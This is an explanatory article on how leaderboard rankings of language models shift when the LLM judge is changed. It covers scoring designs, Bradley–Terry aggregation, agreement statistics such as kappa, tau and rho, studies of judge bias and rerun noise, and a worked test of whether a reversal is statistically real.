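# How model rankings shift when the language model judge is swapped

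## How a language model judge turns answers into a ranking

A language model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Researchers use judges because much of what people ask a chat assistant has no answer key. A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice letter, but not a travel plan or a piece of advice. People can check those, but doing so is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a substitute for human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) described language model judges as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

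Evaluations with a language model judge usually produce a ranking, and many published claims that one model or training method beats another rest on it. Swapping the judge may make two models change places, even if every answer stays the same. Whether this rank reversal occurs depends on the steps between the answers and the ranking.

### From prompts to verdicts

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the ranking process into a set of prompts, a judge, a type of evaluation and a method of aggregation. For example, if 20 candidates (the models or systems under comparison) each answer the same 500 prompts, they produce 10,000 answers, which then stay fixed. The judge reads these answers under written instructions and returns a verdict on each item, which can be a score, a winner or a tie.

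In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and grades it on a scale, say from 1 to 10. The example needs 10,000 of these verdicts. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears (position bias), so evaluators commonly show each pair in both orders, which raises the total to 500 × 20 × 19 = 190,000 verdicts. As a compromise, evaluators can compare each candidate with a fixed baseline, a single reference model, again in both orders, which takes 20,000 verdicts.

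Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge changes, and to miss small differences between answers. Later evidence does not settle which design ranks candidates better. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the two with strong judges, but a clear advantage for pairwise comparison with weaker ones. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ran 48 judge set-ups on answers from 63 systems and found that plain grades matched the human ranking somewhat better than comparisons did. Their comparisons all used a fixed baseline, so this finding does not outright contradict that of Gao and colleagues.

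### From verdicts to a ranking

A ranking from pointwise scores only requires averaging each candidate's scores. Pairwise verdicts are usually converted into a win rate, which is the share of comparisons a candidate wins, counting a tie as half a win. A candidate with 240 wins and 60 ties in 500 comparisons has a win rate of 54%.

Small choices in counting can change a candidate's win rate. Arena-Hard, a benchmark described below, lets the judge mark a preference as strong or slight, and counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one (Yorke 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*). A candidate with 10 strong wins and 20 slight losses would have a win rate of 33% if all preferences counted equally and 60% with this weighting.

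Win rates also depend on the opposition. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, a simple average takes no account of how strong the opponents were. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a single number, its strength. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use it to rank models on the website of that name, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

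P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a candidate that is one unit stronger has a 73% chance. Only differences in strength affect these chances, so analysts set one candidate's strength to zero and choose the values for the others that best fit the recorded results (maximum likelihood).

Suppose X beats a weak opponent 70% of the time and Y beats a strong opponent 50% of the time, while the strong opponent beats the weak one 80% of the time. X has the higher win rate. But if the weak opponent's strength is set to zero, X has a strength of 0.85 and Y has 1.39, so the model ranks Y first and predicts that Y would beat X in about 63% of comparisons. Correcting for opponent strength makes little difference when all candidates meet each other equally often, and Gao and colleagues found mostly the same order from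 both methods. It also makes little difference when every candidate faces the same fixed baseline.

Aggregation can matter more for pointwise scores. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, graded answers to one set of prompts. Averaging its grades produced a ranking that correlated at 0.56 with the human one. When the researchers instead converted the same grades into wins and losses and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the correlation rose to 0.88. Their explanation, for smaller open judges in general, is that these judges give nearly identical grades, and averaging across prompts hides the slight differences within each prompt. Gera and colleagues found no significant effect of the aggregation method across their whole set of language model judges.

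### The benchmarks that made one judge the default

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. In its pointwise form, GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10, and a candidate's score is the mean over all 160 turns. The benchmark's authority came from a comparison of GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the experts' 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

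AlpacaEval compares a candidate model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In the version described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the candidate's answer. The benchmark favored longer answers. When the researchers told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 23%. They then fitted a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers had the same length, which narrowed the range to 42–52%.

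*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts distilled from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4 Turbo writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the candidate's answer with one from an older GPT-4 and picks one of five verdicts. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts per candidate and costs about $20. The default judge in all three benchmarks was a version of GPT-4, so for a while most published scores shared any biases that family of models had.

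By 2026 the benchmarks no longer shared that judge, though their designs were still in use. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Yorke reports that its documentation lists Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. *SPARD* (2026), which proposes a training method, used GPT-4o to judge the creative-writing part and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to judge a separate writing benchmark. Two Arena-Hard v2.0 scores may therefore come from different judges. Researchers now also use MT-Bench to test the judges themselves. Norman and colleagues compared the verdicts of 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, with the benchmark's human votes.

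Researchers rely on these benchmarks to compare alignment methods, which are training procedures meant to make a model behave as people want. These methods commonly use preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and a label from a person or a language model marking the better one. A reward model learns from these labels to give any single answer a numerical score, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. A reward model can also act as a judge by scoring two answers separately and picking the one with the higher score. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests reward models this way.

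DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the assistant without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also removes the frozen copy. It compares the answers' average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not determine the result, and trains the assistant to score the preferred answer higher by a set margin.

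### Agreement on items and agreement on order

Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree on single items, after a correction for the agreement that chance would produce. With p for the observed share of agreement and c for the share expected by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a judge and a person each pick candidate A as the winner in 80 of 100 comparisons, and they agree on 84. If each picked A at random 80% of the time, they would agree on average in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

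Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap. With two labels used equally often, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70, and their raw figure leaves out the items that people called ties.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Take every pair of candidates, and let S be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they order differently. Without ties,

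τ = (S − D) / (S + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three candidates lowers tau from 1 to 0.33, while the same swap in a ranking of ten lowers it only to 0.96. Li and colleagues reported a tau of 0.80 between the first Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena for 20 models, which means that about 19 of the 190 pairs were in a different order.

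A judge can agree poorly with people on individual prompts (low kappa) but still rank the models much as they do (high tau), or the reverse. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A on 60 and B on 40. One judge disagrees with them on 40 prompts, but 20 of its errors help A and 20 help B, so A still wins 60. Another judge errs on only 15 prompts, always in favour of B, so A wins only 45 and B ranks first.

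| | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Win rate of A | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 60% | A |
| Judge with scattered errors | 60% | 0.17 | 60% | A |
| Judge with one-sided errors | 85% | 0.71 | 45% | B |

The first judge gets the ranking exactly right even though it would be a poor source of preference labels, while the second gets the ranking wrong despite excellent accuracy on individual items. Gera and colleagues make the general argument that counting a judge's errors does not show how those errors are distributed across systems. Gao and colleagues saw the effect in practice when they ordered judges by item accuracy and then by the quality of the rankings they produced. The two orders differed substantially, even on the same prompts and systems.

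Errors can also cancel between two judges. Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a comparison of two models, and the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts while the total score moved by 0.18 points out of 100. (About half as many outcomes change when GPT-4.1 simply judges the same answers again.)

### What a new judge changes

A simple additive model shows which differences between judges can alter a ranking:

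score = overall mean + judge severity + candidate quality + judge-by-candidate interaction + noise

Judge severity is how much a judge raises or lowers every candidate's score equally. Candidate quality is a candidate's average standing across the judges. The interaction is the credit or penalty that one judge gives one candidate beyond those two terms. This breakdown comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a fuller version with terms for the prompts.

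In the invented example below, three judges evaluate the same answers from candidates A, B and C, which is called a fully crossed design. Each figure is an average over enough prompts to make noise negligible.

| | A | B | C | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.17 |
| Judge 2 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.17 |
| Judge 3 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 6.67 |
| Candidate's mean | 7.33 | 7.20 | 5.47 | 6.67 |

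Judge 2 gives every candidate exactly one point less than judge 1, so the two differ only in severity and the order stays A, B, C. Judge 3's mean equals the overall mean, so its severity is zero, and without any interaction it would give A 7.33 and B 7.20. It actually gives A 0.33 less and B 0.40 more. These shifts total 0.73, which exceeds the quality gap of 0.13 and puts B 0.6 ahead. C stays last because it is too far behind for judge 3's interaction effects to change its position.

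Subtracting B's score from A's under one judge cancels the overall mean and the judge's severity, leaving the quality gap, the difference between the judge's interactions with A and B, and noise. Without noise, a judge ranks the weaker candidate higher only if its interactions favour that candidate by more than the quality gap.

A judge's severity still matters when someone reads a score on its own, compares it with a pass mark, or compares it with another judge's score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a spread of 219 points in severity between judges on a 1,000-point scale for essays. In a fixed-baseline design, a judge's bias for or against the baseline acts much like severity. It shifts every candidate's win rate in the same direction without changing their order, but it can determine whether a candidate appears to beat the baseline.

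Adding prompts averages out noise but does not remove a judge's preference for a particular model's style, which persists across prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives that a benchmark can reduce this part of the error only by adding judges. Even then, errors shared by all the judges remain, because the paper's statistical model defines quality as average standing with the judges used. For example, most of the judges in Gera and colleagues' study overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They also underrated an older GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

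Closely matched candidates are the most likely to switch places, since a small interaction is enough to reverse their order. When Gao and colleagues counted only pairs of systems with similar human ratings, agreement between judge-based and human rankings fell sharply for almost every set-up, in one case by 25 points of tau. Models trained from the same starting model with different alignment methods tend to be close in this way.

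## How far rankings move when only the judge changes

Changing the judge can leave a ranking almost intact or reorder much of it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges evaluate the same answers from nine models. Two of the judges ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of models differently from human voters, while another ordered 15 differently. Other studies found steadier rankings. How much a ranking changes depends on the candidates and the task as well as on the judge.

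### Five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons

Han and Kim used public Chatbot Arena data from April to July 2025. Each record holds a request, two answers and the user's vote. The researchers kept single-turn conversations in which the user picked a winner, and chose nine models that had been compared with one another often enough. Their final sample has 4,000 records covering 33 of the 36 possible model pairs. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis before requesting any of the verdicts they report.

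The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. A model won only if the judge picked its answer both times; otherwise the pair counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts and another to the human votes.

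They had predicted that judges would disagree with voters on many items (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models much as voters did (median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22, consistent with the first prediction, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the judges' rankings matched the voters' less closely than predicted.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order (of 36) |
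|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 |

The last column follows from tau. If n candidates form N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs and there are no ties, the number of pairs in a different order is

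D = N(1 − τ)/2

Nine models form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.667 means 36 × 0.333/2 = 6 reversed pairs. Two random rankings would differ on 18 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking was only slightly closer to the voters' than a random ranking would be.

Han and Kim compare each judge with the voters rather than with the other judges, but the table still limits how similar two judges can be. Haiku's ranking is 2 pairs away from the human one and Luna's is 15 away, so the two judges must differ from each other on at least 13 pairs and at most 17. Tau between them is therefore between 0.06 and 0.28. In general, if two judges have taus of τ₁ and τ₂ with the same reference ranking, their tau with each other lies in the range

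τ₁ + τ₂ − 1 ≤ τ₁₂ ≤ 1 − |τ₁ − τ₂|

Two judges with the same tau can rank the models differently. Opus and Sonnet both have a tau of 0.667, but their rankings could be identical or differ on as many as 12 pairs of models.

### Which models gained and which lost

Han and Kim also measured which developers' models each judge favoured. For each developer, they took the comparisons in which exactly one of the two models was that developer's, and subtracted those models' win rate among voters from their win rate with the judge. A value of +0.10 means the judge gave those models a win rate 10 percentage points higher than voters did.

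| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

These shifts explain many of the reversals. Voters put Anthropic's three models in the last three places, so half of the 36 pairs match an Anthropic model with a higher-ranked model from another developer. Luna favoured Anthropic's models by a quarter of a win per comparison, which probably accounts for most of its 15 reversals. The Opus and Sonnet judges both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth, which accounts for at least three of the six reversals in each of their rankings.

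Family preference (a later section shows how to estimate it) explains only part of the pattern. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models, but Haiku marked Anthropic's down and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's. Haiku and Flash-Lite have almost the same scoring profiles, although they come from rival companies. Both gave extra credit to models from Google and OpenAI, which took the top four places in the voters' ranking, and less credit to all the others.

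That profile looks like an exaggerated version of the voters' ranking. Gera and colleagues observed similar exaggeration in many of their judges and call it decisiveness. Where people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Such exaggeration widens the gaps between models without changing their order, and in their data the more decisive judges tended to produce more human-like rankings (a correlation of 0.55). Haiku's apparent bias against its own developer may therefore be partly an exaggeration of the voters' low opinion of those three models.

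### What a second judge's agreement is worth

People who have no human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim tested this check with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the 23 pairs of models for which human votes show a statistically significant winner. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion on a pair if its verdicts favoured one model by a statistically significant margin. Precision is the share of these conclusions that match the voters', and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs with a conclusion.

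| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions | Matching voters | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 35% |

Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for pairs, as Han and Kim had predicted. The whole gain came from Luna, where requiring a second judge to agree removed six of the seven wrong conclusions and kept all seven right ones.

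For someone who had started with Haiku, the same check would have done harm. Adding Luna would have thrown away 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its one mistake, lowering precision from 0.96 to 0.88. Adding Flash-Lite would have changed nothing, because the two judges agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. (On single items, too, the judges disagreed with the voter together far more often than independent errors would produce, a problem that the section on combining judges takes up.)

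Without human labels, a user cannot tell which of these situations applies. If two judges often disagree, that is a sign that at least one of them differs from human judgment, but it does not show which one. If they often agree, that is reassuring only to the extent that they would not make the same mistakes.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not reliably help either. For 23 pairs on which voters favoured one model by at least 60 to 40, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts, where the data allowed, and looked for the smallest size that reproduced the voters' preference at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of these pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on 8. But Sonnet never reached the 95% standard on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge either favoured the model that most voters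 did not, or its win rate was too close to 50%. A judge-by-candidate interaction produces the first kind of failure, and collecting more verdicts then only increases confidence in the wrong order.

### How much weight the study can bear

The comparison covers only nine models, and the human ranking is itself uncertain. Ten of the 33 pairs had no significant winner among voters, so a ranking that differs from the human order on two pairs may differ only by chance. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same error and tie rates as the real ones, but with errors placed at random. Every observed tau fell within the range the simulation produced. The taus alone therefore cannot show that the judges' errors were systematic, and the differences between developers are better evidence for that.

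Each comparison has only one vote, which records what one user liked rather than which answer was correct. The larger Claude judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the reversals by Opus and Sonnet could be improvements.

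Luna is the biggest uncertainty because the replication result depends on it, and it ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor performance. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so turning reasoning off doesn't by itself make a judge perform badly, though it may have hurt Luna more. Without Luna, the median tau of the remaining judges rises to 0.78, still below the predicted 0.8. The researchers also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for reasons they describe as logistical.

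### Studies that found steadier rankings

The expectation that Han and Kim tested came largely from two earlier studies. Gao and colleagues compared 12 judges on 18 models, which form 153 pairs. In pairwise comparisons on the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4 Turbo ordered 12 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B did so for 14, and GPT-4o for 15 (taus of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80). Swapping one of these judges for another would have left most of the ranking in place. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023 and a weak judge, ordered 63 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena.

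Even capable judges' results varied with the prompts. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the three leading judges fell only slightly, to taus between 0.75 and 0.78, but Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.69 to 0.32. The same model ranked first in Gera and colleagues' table, with a tau of 0.83, when it graded single answers on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The format may explain much of this difference, since in Gao and colleagues' study, too, Qwen's average grades had a far higher tau on the AlpacaEval prompts (0.71) than its pairwise verdicts did.

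Gera and colleagues' results show that the question put to a judge can matter more than the choice of judge. The ten best judge models, each in its best set-up, had taus between 0.78 and 0.83. Across all set-ups, taus ranged from 0.36 to 0.83, and Mistral Large alone covered nearly all of that range. It reached 0.81 on the five-step scale. When the researchers instead asked it whether an answer was good and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", its tau was only 0.36 to 0.42 with all but one way of aggregating.

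Both studies measured agreement with people, so they show the effect of a swap only indirectly. Gera and colleagues warn that two judges with the same tau can still rank models differently. By the inequality above, two judges that each have a tau of 0.82 with the human ranking could have a tau as low as 0.64 with each other.

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared judges directly. The benchmark gives a model profiles of several people, in text, images and voice recordings, and asks a question about one person. In about half of the items, that person is not among the profiles and the model should decline to answer. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers of 11 models, and the researchers then repeated the judging with GPT-5.6-sol and with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

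They report Spearman's rho, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. If d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is usually higher than tau for the same pair of rankings. Haiku's tau of 0.889, for example, goes with a rho of 0.967.

| New judge | Rho for overall accuracy | Rho for accuracy on answerable items | Same model in first place |
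|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.91 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.63 | Yes |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the main ranking is reasonably robust to the choice of judge. But overall accuracy includes the items where the model should decline, which a program scores by searching for phrases such as "cannot determine". Those scores stay the same whichever judge is used, so a rho of 0.91 partly reflects scores that could not have changed. The figures for answerable items are a fairer test because the judge scores all of those items. A rho of 0.66 typically goes with a tau of a little under 0.5, or roughly 14 reversed pairs out of 55.

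*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings moved even more. On the project's website, users submit a dataset and a question, then vote between complete analyses by two anonymous models. Three judges gave their own verdicts on 500 of these comparisons, covering 12 models, and the researchers fitted a separate leaderboard to each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with voters on single comparisons | Rho with the human leaderboard |
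|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The three judges have almost the same item agreement, but some of their leaderboards are closer to the human one than others. Some of the spread must be noise, since 500 comparisons across 66 possible pairs of models average fewer than eight per pair. Sun and colleagues also found a real difference in taste between users and judges. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, against an average of 57% for the judges, while the judges more often chose the analysis that used more tools and produced more files.

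### What makes a ranking robust or fragile

The quality gap between two candidates matters most. Suppose that each judge's interaction with each candidate is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and that noise is negligible. The chance that a judge reverses two candidates whose true quality differs by g is Φ(−g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

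| Quality gap | One judge reverses the true order | Two judges disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Changing the judge is very unlikely to reorder candidates four units apart, but the order of candidates half a unit apart is close to random. Gaps between real systems can be very small. Gao and colleagues observed the 25-point fall in tau among pairs within about 40 Chatbot Arena rating points of each other, a gap at which the better model wins only about 56% of votes. They had already excluded pairs whose order was unclear from the human votes, so uncertainty about the human order is unlikely to explain the fall.

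In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker argue that measures of a judge's inconsistency are a poor guide to how well it ranks models. Changed verdicts between runs, position bias, circular preferences and disagreement with people all depend on how close the two candidates are. The comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often those that matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

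This argument is sound for someone who wants the broad order of many models. It is less useful for choosing between the best two, or between two alignment methods applied to the same starting model, because the only comparison that matters then is a close one. Some judges also make errors on pairs that are not close. Luna reached the wrong conclusion on seven pairs for which voters had a statistically significant favourite.

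Adding candidates can raise tau even when no single comparison becomes more reliable. In the same model of judges' interactions, if the candidates are spaced evenly, one unit apart, a judge reverses any two neighbours 24% of the time, however many candidates there are. The judge's average tau with the true ranking is about 0.75 for 5 candidates, 0.87 for 10 and 0.93 for 20, because in a longer list a larger share of the pairs are far apart and hard to confuse. Adding some obviously weak models to a benchmark can therefore raise its correlation with human rankings. For the same reason, a tau of 0.82 across Gera and colleagues' dozens of systems is not directly comparable with 0.82 across Han and Kim's nine.

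How far rankings move depends on the task, because some tasks leave judges more room to apply different standards. In Omni-Persona the judge decides whether an answer is correct, and GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the original judge on 81% to 92% of items, depending on the model. Judging a data analysis depends more on preference. In 37 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in only 41%. A ranking of models that differ in polish and rigour will therefore change depending on who judges them. Language seems to matter less, since Han and Kim found similar taus for English and non-English conversations.

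Rankings can still shift when the task is clear, as Omni-Persona's rho of 0.66 on answerable items shows. This may be partly because some models score so similarly. In the benchmark's published results, one small model and two further-trained versions of it answered 34.0%, 33.5% and 34.0% of these items correctly, so a few changed verdicts would reorder them.

A judge can be capable and still not share the preferences behind the reference ranking. Very small general-purpose judges ranked models poorly in Gao and colleagues' tests, but among larger judges, size is a poor guide to how closely a ranking will match the reference. In Gera and colleagues' study, a reward model with 8 billion parameters reached a tau of 0.82, about the same as GPT-4o, and Haiku's ranking was closer to the voters' ranking than Opus's was.

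### Reversals that a high correlation hides

Suppose a judge ranks 20 models and puts the bottom 15 in the right order but reverses the top five, so the best model comes fifth. Only 10 of the 190 pairs are out of order, so tau is still 0.89 and rho is 0.97. Gao and colleagues put the rho between the standard automatic benchmarks and Chatbot Arena at around 0.95, so a rho that high doesn't rule out serious errors about which model is best.

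Real judges make errors of this kind. Most of the judges that overrated Athene-70B in Gera and colleagues' study still agreed fairly well with people overall. Even for the two best judges in Han and Kim's study, the correlations don't show which models changed places. With nine models, a tau of 0.889 and a rho of 0.967 mean that two separate pairs of neighbours have swapped. One pair could be the first and second models, or the eighth and ninth, which hardly anyone would mind.

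The winner can stay the same even when the correlation is low. Both new judges in Omni-Persona kept the original top model in first place, though they reordered the rest considerably on answerable items. If a comparison is meant to pick a winner, the useful check is whether the leading candidates keep their order under the new judge, and by what margin. Gao and colleagues' tau for closely matched systems applies the same idea to a whole leaderboard.

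## Separating judge effects from noise, answer order and prompt wording

A model's rank can change even when the judge stays the same. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers three times under the same instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, then 7th, then 11th among 28 models. Several models ranked near it scored within about two points of it, so a small change in its score was enough to move it. If the second run had used a different judge, readers would probably have attributed the change in rank to the judge.

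Before attributing a ranking reversal to a new judge, an evaluator has to rule out chance variation between runs, answer order, the wording of the judging prompt, the choice of baseline and chance differences in which prompts were sampled.

### Running the old judge again

Evaluators usually fix the judge's version and set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero, but its verdicts still vary between runs. A likely reason is that cloud services process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this by having a judge on their own server repeatedly rank the same sets of ten solutions. Its rankings differed between runs 1.3% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and about 11% when it was busy with other requests.

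*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the answers of ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini's flips mostly cancelled out. Gemini ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, though some neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. With the two Sonnet judges in the study, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

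GPT-4.1 was less repeatable in Yorke's study, where its verdict changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of prompts when it was rerun. When Yorke told it to give a verdict without reasoning first, that figure fell to 5.6%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A judge can therefore be more repeatable because it distinguishes less between answers.

To find out how much two judges differ beyond this noise, run each of them twice and compute

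excess disagreement = disagreement between the judges − average of the two judges' disagreement with themselves

Suppose that on some prompt the old judge picks A with probability p and the new judge picks A with probability q, without ties. The two judges disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the old judge and 2q(1 − q) for the new one. The disagreement between judges exceeds the average of these two rates by (p − q)². This excess averages zero over the prompts only if p and q are equal on every prompt. Yorke used this measure for changes of instructions, but could not use it for the switch from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash because only GPT-4.1 had repeat runs.

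Ayyagari made a similar comparison for conclusions about which of two models is better. Of 15 head-to-head results expected from the models' reputations, 12 held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them. A ranking can therefore depend on the choice of judge even when one judge reproduces it perfectly across repeated runs.

Zhu and Zhang also reported a median Spearman correlation of only 0.40 between two rankings of the same candidates made in the same session. The correlation was low mostly because the candidates were practically tied. The model was estimating how likely each of four partly shown arithmetic solutions was to end in the right answer. In about 84% of tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth.

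Their next experiment was closer to an ordinary evaluation. A judge ranked ten solutions, and the researchers sent 100 identical requests again the next day. The full order was the same in 78 cases, the top choice was the same in 95, and 98.6% of individual pairs kept their order. Reruns on the same day agreed no better than reruns on different days, so an evaluator can measure this noise in a single day.

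### A reversal from 52% to 48%

Suppose candidates A and B answer the same 500 prompts. A wins 260 of them (52%) under the old judge and 240 (48%) under the new one. There are no ties, and the judges pick different winners on 150 prompts (30%). Since A has 20 fewer wins under the new judge, 85 of those verdicts changed from A to B and 65 from B to A.

Score each prompt −1 if it moved to B, +1 if it moved to A and 0 if it stayed the same. Then

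mean change = (65 − 85) / 500 = −0.04

variance = 150/500 − 0.04² = 0.2984

standard error = √(0.2984 / 500) = 0.0244

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, is −4 ± 4.8 points, or −8.8 to +0.8. It includes zero, so the data do not establish that the new judge changed A's win rate. Treating the two win rates as coming from separate sets of prompts would give a wider interval, ±6.2 points, because it ignores that the judges agreed on 350 prompts.

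The ranking reverses only if A's true win rate is above 50% with one judge and below 50% with the other. An interval for the difference between the two win rates could exclude zero without a reversal, since the true rates might be 54% and 51%. Each win rate here has a margin of error of ±4.4 points, so neither judge's results establish a winner. Distinguishing a win rate of 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 prompts.

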